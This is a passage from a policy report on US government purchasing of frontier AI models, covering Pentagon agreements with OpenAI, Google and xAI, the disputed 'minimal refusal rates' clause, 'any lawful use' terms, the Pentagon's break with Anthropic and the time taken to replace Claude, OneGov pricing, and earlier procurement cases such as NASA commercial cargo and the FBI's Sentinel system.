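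The sums were small for the companies too. OpenAI reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The contract ceiling would have been 2 percent of that, and the initial commitment was 0.02 percent. A buyer that spends so little cannot expect much influence from threatening to switch suppliers, although companies may value the Pentagon for other reasons, such as its reputation as a customer.

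### What an official could check

The agreements ask for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." No official could refuse a delivery on the basis of that sentence. The more specific terms mostly describe activities:

| Released term | What an official could check | What nobody could check from the released wording |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the companies' best models | Whether staff can use them | How well they must perform |
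| Briefings on model performance and future trends | Dates, speakers and slides | Whether the companies left out bad news |
| Tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis | Whether engineers and policy experts took part | Whether anyone made better decisions afterward |
| Seminars on responsible AI, led by Google | How many Google held | Whether staff changed how they work |
| Risk forecasting and "threat ideation" | Whether a forecast arrived | Whether it was any good |
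| Feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy | Whether the company gave any | Whether the advice served the Pentagon or the company |
| "Iterative refinement" of models for intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems | Whether a new version arrived | How much better it had to be, and at what |

An official could confirm that a company did what it promised without learning whether the Pentagon gained anything. Such an agreement resembles a level-of-effort contract, which buys an amount of work instead of a result. Maven's officials had the same difficulty with their weekly deliveries.

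The redacted parts of the agreements may contain better tests. It also makes sense to leave a prototype's requirements somewhat open. The Air Force program that Howell and colleagues studied got better results when companies proposed their own ideas, and a first commitment of $2 million limits the loss if nothing useful comes of it. But the Army headset went through years of testing without a minimum score, and the same could happen to these prototypes. The Pentagon needs at least one minimum score for each intended use before it moves any of them into production.

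Risk forecasting is the hardest of these terms to judge. The contracts justify it on the grounds that developers know what their next models will be able to do and can help the military "avoid strategic surprise." Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and tended to stress risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Both points can be true, since developers know the most about their unreleased models and also have the strongest reason to describe them favorably.

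The Pentagon could make the forecasts easier to check by asking for dated predictions with probabilities. For example, a company might predict a 60 percent chance that its next model can break into a particular test network without human help. Officials could score such predictions a year later and compare the four companies. Independent testers could run some of the tests, which would also address Khlaaf's objection that companies should not judge their own products.

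The strategy feedback creates a similar conflict of interest. A company that sells AI models will find it hard to advise a customer to buy fewer of them. Canada's border agency let GC Strategies help write the requirements for a contract that the company then won, and the Pentagon's terms would create a similar problem if the suppliers' advice shapes later purchases. Officials can compare advice from the four suppliers, but all four benefit if the Pentagon uses more AI.

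The Pentagon may in turn give the companies test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. This should help them build something useful, but it also gives them an advantage over any newcomer that later competes for the work.

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality. Outsiders can see that the Pentagon expanded its order, but not whether the additions were more specific than the original terms. One visible addition, dated February 27, 2026, lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help staff set up and use the system. Officials can easily count the engineers OpenAI provides, but a unit that relies on them every day may find it harder to change suppliers because the people who know how its system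 works are OpenAI employees.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The released files include a version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, that covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models." It defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates." A refusal is a response that turns down a request, usually for safety reasons. The files do not specify which requests the Pentagon meant.

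The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the news site had asked for only final, signed contracts, and that none of the files it received was labeled a draft. The article also describes a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version, P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the text with the refusal clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.

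Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was. Tiedeman promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

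OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the clause in an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that it had never agreed to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. Neither supplied the final text. The February 27 agreement has the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

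The Pentagon evidently wanted a model that rarely refused, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause. There is no good evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. The February 6 signature shows that the two sides agreed on some version of P00003, but not which version. The documents also don't show how often the models OpenAI delivered refuse military requests.

The episode is stronger evidence about the government's record-keeping. Officials cleared the wrong document for release, if the later account is correct, and the government's own lawyer then vouched for it. A contracting officer's representative working from the same file could have held OpenAI to a term that was not in its contract, or missed one that was. An auditor would first have to determine which version was in force. One mistaken file does not establish how often this happens, but the Pentagon could address the problem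 at little cost by keeping the signed text of each amendment in one place, clearly separated from drafts.

### "Any lawful use"

The refusal clause was part of a larger change in who decides how the military may use AI. In June 2025, OpenAI said that every use under its new agreement had to be consistent with its own usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. That language lets the military use the product in any way the law permits, even if the supplier's policy forbids it.

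Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that Hegseth's memo also directed officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." This could cover a model's built-in refusals as well as usage limits in the contract. GSA drafted a similar rule for civilian agencies that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

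The government has a serious argument for such language, because elected leaders and courts, unlike private companies, answer for the use of force. A commander also needs to know that a system will not stop working mid-operation because its supplier disapproves. But the law barely covers some new uses of AI, so "lawful" can permit a great deal.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" on February 27, after about three days of negotiation, for use of its models on the military's classified networks. It also published three limits and parts of the contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract wording is narrower than the limits:

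| OpenAI's stated limit | Published contract wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | The published text does not define surveillance |
| No use to direct autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | The Pentagon writes the policy |
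| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities" | The limit applies only where a rule already requires approval |

On March 2, after protests from users and tech employees, OpenAI added the surveillance wording shown in the table. The addition also covers tracking people with personal data that the government buys from companies. OpenAI said that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it by March 3. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three limits.

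OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi found a case for OpenAI's reading of that passage, but not of the passage on surveillance. The full contract might settle the question.

### Can a contract regulate military AI?

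Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argues that contracts are a weak substitute for legislation. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so another developer can accept looser terms. It also requires no public debate beforehand. The surveillance clause changed because of a public backlash, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on social media.

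Enforcement is the larger problem. Suppose a military office uses a model to sort through purchased phone-location data, and the supplier thinks the contract forbids this. The office decides for itself that the use is lawful and finishes the analysis in an afternoon. Under a standard FAR contract, the supplier generally has to keep working while it pursues a claim, and the most it can usually win is money. Under an OTA, it may not have even that process, because the usual law on contract disputes does not apply and the parties have to negotiate their own dispute process. The supplier might be able to end the agreement, but that would withdraw the whole product, and the office would already have finished the analysis.

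Tillipman adds that the developer may not have a contract with the government. When a military unit accesses a model through another company's platform, the limits on using the model may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies. Suppliers raised the same problem with GSA's proposed AI clause.

OpenAI reasonably replies that its limits do not depend on lawsuits. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of installing them on weapons or other devices, controls the safety software that screens requests, and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. If these controls work as OpenAI describes, the company can block a forbidden request before anyone sees an answer. Tillipman accepts that this may be the most meaningful protection available, but asks which contract term takes precedence if the software blocks a use that the law allows.

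Whether a supplier can legally design its software to refuse lawful requests may depend on the contract's wording, so the wording may matter more than Tillipman's argument suggests. As thezvi describes the negotiations, both sides believed that a bare "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build in refusals of lawful and otherwise safe requests, while an explicit prohibition would give the supplier the right to block the prohibited use. This account relies partly on private sources, and thezvi does not vouch for the legal theory. If the theory is right, a supplier needs contract limits to have the right to block such uses and technical controls to block them in practice.

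A contract can also restrict the government more than the law does. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel quoted by thezvi, noted that intelligence agencies may currently analyze commercially purchased data about Americans. He called the new clause a needed restriction if both sides carry it out in good faith, but explained how a determined government lawyer could get around it. US intelligence law defines surveillance mainly as intercepting communications, so searching purchased data might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a particular mosque might not count either.

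OpenAI could close some of these gaps by defining the three words. It could also ask for a record of relevant searches that an outside inspector may examine. The February 27 agreement has a section called "System Oversight," but the government redacted all of it. None of the released xAI or Google documents contain such a section. Those companies' agreements for classified networks may contain one, but The Intercept had not yet received them.

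The contract is worth having but should not be the main rule. It can give a developer grounds to refuse a harmful use today, while Congress may take years to pass a law. But a limit that binds only one of several suppliers mostly determines which supplier gets the work. Altman told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively promise to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Only a law or a binding government-wide rule would remove that competitive pressure.

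### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI systems on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Pentagon left out Anthropic, which it had labeled a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use.

OpenAI and xAI had already accepted terms for classified work that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. In a later letter to Hegseth about putting xAI's Grok on classified systems, Senator Warren again questioned how xAI had won its original award. The prices and most terms of the May agreements remain unknown.

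Having seven suppliers should make the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, if units can move their work between suppliers. It also weakens each developer's ability to insist on limits, because the Pentagon can buy from another supplier when one refuses a use, just as it could when one charges too much.

### OneGov's low prices

Civilian agencies buy from the same developers on very different terms. GSA negotiates discounts that the whole government can use through its OneGov program. The first AI offers, from 2025, had very low flat fees. GSA's acting head of purchasing, Laura Stanton, explained that agencies had wanted to try the tools before committing to a lengthy purchase.

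As those offers expire, GSA is moving to usage-based pricing. Its new agreement with OpenAI runs for 27 months, from October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies get a 50 percent discount on usage, with no minimum order. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company will waive its usual license fee of $15 per user per month. State, local and tribal governments can get the same offer.

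These terms are easier to check than the Pentagon's. An agency can compare its bill with its usage, and it can stop buying at any time. It still has to test for itself whether the answers were accurate or saved any work, because the bill doesn't show that. OpenAI promises to help customers estimate their usage and control their spending. This may be useful, but OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it is paid by usage.

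GSA estimates that OneGov's AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion and says they expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 in savings per employee. GSA does not explain in its announcement what it compared the prices with. If it used list prices, the figure overstates the savings, because few agencies would have bought a full-price license for every employee. The figure also does not show how much the developers received.

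The larger risk is a price increase when the discount ends. The benefits agency in the earlier example, with 5,000 employees and usage that would cost $2 million a year at the standard price, pays $1 million under the offer. If OpenAI returned to its standard prices in 2029, the agency would pay $2 million for usage and $900,000 in license fees, almost three times as much for the same work. OpenAI may well extend the discount, and prices across the industry have been falling quickly. But the agency will bargain from a much better position if it has kept a rival's model ready. GSA's USAi platform and its offers from other developers make that fairly cheap.

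## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test of supplier dependence

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is one of the most direct tests of how hard it is to leave an AI supplier. From July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four frontier AI developers, but its classified work depended on Anthropic alone. When the two sides fell out in early 2026, officials had to replace a model that military staff and contractors were already using.

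### From first use to ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Tillipman notes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

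Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the agreement worth up to $200 million.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" then made the demand department policy.

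Mistrust grew further after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to Palantir and the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude in the operation.

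On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses." If Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refused |
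| February 27 | President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth ordered the designation |
| March 3 | Hegseth signed the formal determination, which reached Anthropic the next day |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| March 9 | Anthropic sued in two courts |
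| March 26 | The California court suspended the February orders and one designation |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend a second designation |
| August 27 | The California court overturned the first designation |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the second |
| Early October | The Pentagon reportedly stopped using Anthropic's products |
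| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Hegseth announced the designation on social media four days before signing it, so some accounts date it to February and others to March. The talks had not quite ended by March 4, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

The August ruling left the dispute unresolved because Hegseth had acted under two laws. The first lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The California court found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing them in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

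The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that Anthropic's restrictions met this broader test, whatever the company's motives. They concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion, not suppliers that openly enforce their terms. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

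The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear it. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

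The rulings are compatible on one technical point that matters for any buyer. The California court found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the model does not change by itself. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber." The Pentagon could therefore keep running an existing model without Anthropic's help, but it depended on Anthropic for the next one. That dependence is serious because the leading model in the field changes every few months.

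### How long the replacement took

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. GSA suspended it on the USAi platform on February 27, and it was off the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. But replacing a tool takes longer than blocking it. The health department told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives," after the president had ordered them to stop using Claude. The agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

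The Pentagon took much longer. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and combatant commanders were calling small defense AI companies in April. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026).

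On September 10 Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Everything on Maven, which runs on Palantir's software, had moved "months ago." The 180-day deadline had expired on September 1, so the remaining work was already late. A Korean account of a BBC story, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reported on October 6 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. By that account, replacement took just over seven months from Hegseth's order.

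The military kept using Claude in the meantime. The Intercept cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that US Central Command used it in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. This did not necessarily break the ban, since Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. But it shows that commanders could not or would not stop using the model immediately. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

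Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Seven months is therefore the time needed to switch when the supplier cooperates and its model is still in place and working. A bankruptcy or a sudden withdrawal would have been a harsher test.

### The missing figures

| Question | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Just over seven months | Whether "90%" counted systems, users or tasks |
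| What needed rebuilding? | Contractors' products that contained Claude | A list of those systems and the hours of work |
| What did it cost? | No published total | Bills for re-engineering, testing and retraining, and who paid them |
| Were rivals ready? | Willing in February, still in testing in June | Test results, and the date each model could take over |
| Did the work suffer? | Officials and Palantir say it did not | An independent comparison before and after |

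The most serious gap is the lack of a figure for what it would cost the Pentagon to leave Anthropic. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement does not measure that cost. Neither does the "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue that Anthropic feared losing if the full restrictions stood, since that loss would fall on Anthropic.

Technology trade associations gave the California court the best available description of the burden on contractors. They reported canceled contracts, frozen partnerships and a need for contractors to "reengineer their government offerings." The associations supported Anthropic in the case, and they did not estimate the cost of the reengineering. The burden also extended beyond defense, as one company switched from Claude to a rival model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

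Rivals signed quickly. OpenAI reached its classified-network deal on the day of Hegseth's order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). But the Pentagon's own staff and outside cloud companies test a new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it, and a competitor's model presumably needs similar checks before it can replace Claude. Hegseth was right in February that other vendors existed, but none of their models was yet doing the work Claude did.

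The claims about quality come mostly from people with a stake in the answer. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but speed and popularity do not show that a model identifies the right target. Shyam Sankar is the technology chief of Palantir, which sells the software in which the replacement took place. He said the replacement had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

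One unnamed official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, such as the inability to build agents, rather than the models available there, so the gap is weak evidence that switching away from Claude slows work.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that a private company must not restrict lawful military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, this was a defect in the proposal, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier to respond. The two sides could have fixed it by agreeing on the exceptions in advance.

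The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle is much weaker. Anthropic could not see how the military used the deployed model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon had also not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2. And the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential, which is hard to reconcile with calling it too dangerous to use.

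Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but argued that contracts should limit some uses of its model. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The reliability argument deserves weight because a developer knows its model's failures well, but the Pentagon could check it through testing, and it may stop applying as models improve. The surveillance argument is better addressed to Congress.

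Compliance with Anthropic's limits was also hard to check. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A supplier that cannot tell how a customer uses its product has to take the customer's word that it is complying with the contract.

A third reading is that neither side had settled the terms before the Pentagon came to depend on Claude. Tillipman traces the conflict to Hegseth's January memo, which clashed with arrangements already in force. This reading is the most useful for procurement, but it isn't quite right, because the two limits had been in the terms from the beginning and the companies whose platforms carried Claude had accepted them. Nobody seems to have settled what would happen if the Pentagon changed its mind: how long Claude would stay available, which uses could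 continue, and who would pay for the transition. Hegseth ended up setting the transition period in a social media post.

The Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic in the ordinary way. The California court noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor, and *D.C. Circuit Review*, a summary on the law blog Notice & Comment, remarked that the Pentagon had not wound down the relationship through the usual procurement channels. Better exit terms could have separated the question of how to replace a supplier from the argument over who should limit military AI, though they would not have settled that argument.

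### Easier to leave than older software

Seven months is fast by the standards of older government systems. The Navy's ship command, for example, stayed with Microsoft's cloud because it expected that it would have to rebuild its system if it left. Language models are probably easier to replace because they all accept instructions in ordinary language and several companies sell close substitutes. If the benefits agency replaced the model in its claims software, it would have to adjust its instructions and repeat its acceptance tests, but it could keep its case files and most of its procedures.

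The Pentagon likewise changed the model inside Maven but kept Palantir's software around it. The migration is therefore good evidence about dependence on a model but little evidence about dependence on Palantir's platform, which connects the model to military data and could be far harder to replace.

This switch was also easier than most because the president had ordered it, large companies were competing for the work, and the Pentagon had used Claude for only about two years. An ordinary agency with one overworked contracting officer could expect to move more slowly. The government was also still interested in Anthropic's newest technology. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports cited by the California court.

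The Pentagon wanted to change the terms, not the price, so the case does not test the prediction that incumbents overcharge at renewal. Hart and colleagues expect a dependent buyer to be weak when it wants new terms, but the government could threaten Anthropic's business with other customers, which few buyers can do. Suppliers that fear the same treatment might later charge more or stay away, although seven companies signed classified-network agreements in May, two months after the designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

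Michael has since called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind its rivals. The department now wants several models available at once. Outsiders could judge whether keeping several available is worth the expense if the Pentagon published the cost of moving away from Claude.

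## Technology purchases that went well

Some large technology purchases have succeeded under conditions much like those of purchases that failed. NASA paid companies to develop spacecraft that it had barely specified. The FBI finished a computer system after years of trouble with contractors. The government committed billions of dollars to COVID-19 vaccines through agreements that avoided many of the usual rules. All three produced something that worked, although the spacecraft and the FBI's system were years late.

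### NASA's commercial cargo program

In 2005 NASA needed a new way to supply the International Space Station, because it planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010. It set aside $500 million to help companies develop their own cargo spacecraft, using Space Act Agreements, NASA's version of OTAs. According to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), a history NASA published, the agency asked for the ability to carry 8,400 kilograms of cargo a year. It let the companies choose the vehicle's size, the number of flights and the launch site.

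NASA paid a fixed sum each time a company completed a milestone, such as a design review or a test flight, and the company covered any cost overrun. Some milestones required proof that the company had raised enough private money. NASA gave up its usual right to end a deal for any reason, but could still end one if the company missed a milestone.

In August 2006 NASA signed agreements worth $278 million with SpaceX and $207 million with Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler passed its first technical reviews on schedule but raised only $300 million of the $500 million it needed. NASA extended the deadline, then ended the agreement in October 2007 after spending $32.1 million on it, about 16 percent of its value. Four days later NASA opened a new competition, and in February 2008 it chose Orbital Sciences as the replacement.

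Kistler's president argued that investors had stayed away because NASA would not promise to buy any flights. That was probably part of the reason, but such a promise would have moved much of the risk back to NASA.

NASA had nearly depended on Kistler alone. In 2004 it planned to give Kistler, then in bankruptcy, a sole-source contract for flight data. SpaceX, a two-year-old start-up, protested to GAO and won. Without that protest, NASA might have had no second company to turn to when Kistler ran out of money.

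The program office never had more than 14 civil servants. It could call on engineers from across NASA to check milestones, and a venture capitalist helped it judge the companies' finances. Management took about 5 percent of the budget, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a traditional NASA program. A small office can therefore buy technology well if it can call on experts.

SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013) found that SpaceX had fallen nearly three years behind schedule and Orbital more than two. In fiscal 2011 NASA added milestones that raised the fixed payments to $396 million for SpaceX and from $170 million to $288 million for Orbital. By then the Shuttle was about to retire, and Hackler writes that NASA regarded the companies as "too important to fail." In total NASA invested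 about $788 million, and the companies contributed about $1 billion.

### How much NASA saved

Hackler puts the cost of developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket at about $400 million, up to ten times less than NASA had projected. But NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) contains several projections, and the size of the saving depends on which one is used:

| NASA's estimate | Cost in 2010 dollars |
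|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional NASA approach | $3,977 million |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus | $1,383 million |
| Revised estimate, fixed price | $443 million |

NASA revised its estimates after staff visited SpaceX and learned that the rocket reused more existing hardware than they had assumed. The traditional estimate of nearly $4 billion therefore resulted partly from poor information.

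The $939 million difference between the two revised estimates does not measure the benefit of a fixed price either. About half, $483 million, is the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for problems, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. The rest comes from NASA's untested assumptions that a fixed-price project would have stable requirements, a more efficient team and no government oversight.

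Even so, the rocket was cheap: the revised cost-plus estimate is more than three times its actual cost. NASA did not analyze the reasons in detail. SpaceX credited its small workforce, limited infrastructure and practice of doing work in-house. It estimated that each dollar of work sent to subcontractors cost $3 to $5 because of their overhead and profit. The agreement let SpaceX work this way, but another company might not have done so under the same agreement.

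### Two spacecraft and one rocket

In December 2008, NASA signed fixed-price contracts with SpaceX for 12 supply flights to the International Space Station and with Orbital for eight. The contracts were worth $3.5 billion in total. Neither company had yet flown to the station, and NASA tied payments to planned launch dates instead of the results of the demonstration flights.

NASA then asked Orbital for a pressurized capsule in place of the unpressurized one it was building, which forced a redesign and delayed the work. NASA was slow to adjust its payments as the launch dates slipped, so Orbital was on track to receive up to 70 percent of the money for six missions before its demonstration flight. The inspector general questioned roughly $150 million of that money. NASA replied that waiting to build the hardware would have been riskier than paying early. Orbital did deliver, but by paying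 early NASA had weakened one of its best protections once it urgently needed the cargo.

NASA now depends heavily on SpaceX. Only SpaceX's capsule can bring experiments back to Earth. Northrop Grumman, which acquired Orbital's business, still supplies the station with its own capsule, but that capsule currently needs SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket to get there. Dodson (2026) reported in *NASA Science, Cargo Launch Aboard Northrop Grumman CRS-25* that the latest one launched on November 29. A third supplier, Sierra Space, is late with its spaceplane, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA's Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*.

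NASA's Office of Inspector General had already warned in *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) about relying on a single launch provider. If a fault grounded the Falcon 9, both of NASA's working cargo services would stop. An agency that wants a real alternative therefore has to check both how many suppliers it has and what they depend on.

### The FBI's case files

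The FBI tried twice to replace its obsolete system for managing investigations. The two attempts make a better comparison than most because the agency and the basic need stayed the same.

The FBI hired the contractor SAIC in June 2001 and expected a first version of the Virtual Case File in December 2003. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the Virtual Case File was still incomplete. The auditors blamed poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements, among other problems. The FBI blamed SAIC for faulty software. The article *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* concluded that the FBI shared the blame because it lacked technical and management expertise. The $170 million project included $105 million worth of unusable code, and the FBI abandoned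 it in March 2005.

The inspector general advised the FBI to freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract and to make sure the contractor understood them (DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit II*). In March 2006, the FBI gave Lockheed Martin a $305 million contract for the replacement, Sentinel, divided into four phases (DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit IV* (2008)).

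Dividing the work into phases did not keep Sentinel out of trouble. By October 2010 the FBI had spent $405 million of the project's $451 million budget and completed only two phases, according to the inspector general's figures reported by The Washington Times (2010). The hardest development work remained. The FBI then began managing the project directly and put Sentinel into use in July 2012.

| | Virtual Case File | Sentinel under Lockheed Martin | Sentinel under direct FBI management |
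|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $170 million | $405 million for the whole program by October 2010 | About $36 million more |
| Result | Abandoned | Two of four phases finished | In use, without some planned features |

The reported figures make the last stage look cheaper than it was. InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* reported the inspector general's finding that the final estimate of $441 million left out $60 million in operating and maintenance costs that the original budget had included. Adding them brings the total to $501 million, or 11 percent over budget. The FBI also inherited whatever was usable from the earlier phases and saved work by dropping features.

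Sentinel was still a success. In a 2014 review, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that most FBI employees routinely used it, and those surveyed reported an overall positive effect on their work, despite some concerns. The change in management is a plausible reason the FBI finally finished the project. The HealthCare.gov repair also went better once government managers worked directly with the engineers. But by 2010 the FBI had also learned from nearly a decade of mistakes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of management.

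### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the health and defense departments began Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. They supported six candidates. GAO found in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that officials had chosen vaccines that worked in different ways so that the program could still succeed if one technology failed.

The government signed production awards for the six candidates between July and November 2020, before regulators had authorized any of them. It therefore shared the financial risk that a vaccine would fail. The Food and Drug Administration authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 11 and the Moderna vaccine a week later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

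Success was unusually easy to recognize. Companies had to show in clinical trials that their vaccines worked, and the regulator, not the suppliers or the purchasing officials, decided whether the evidence was good enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) describes how the buyers also had scientific help from the National Institutes of Health and other health agencies.

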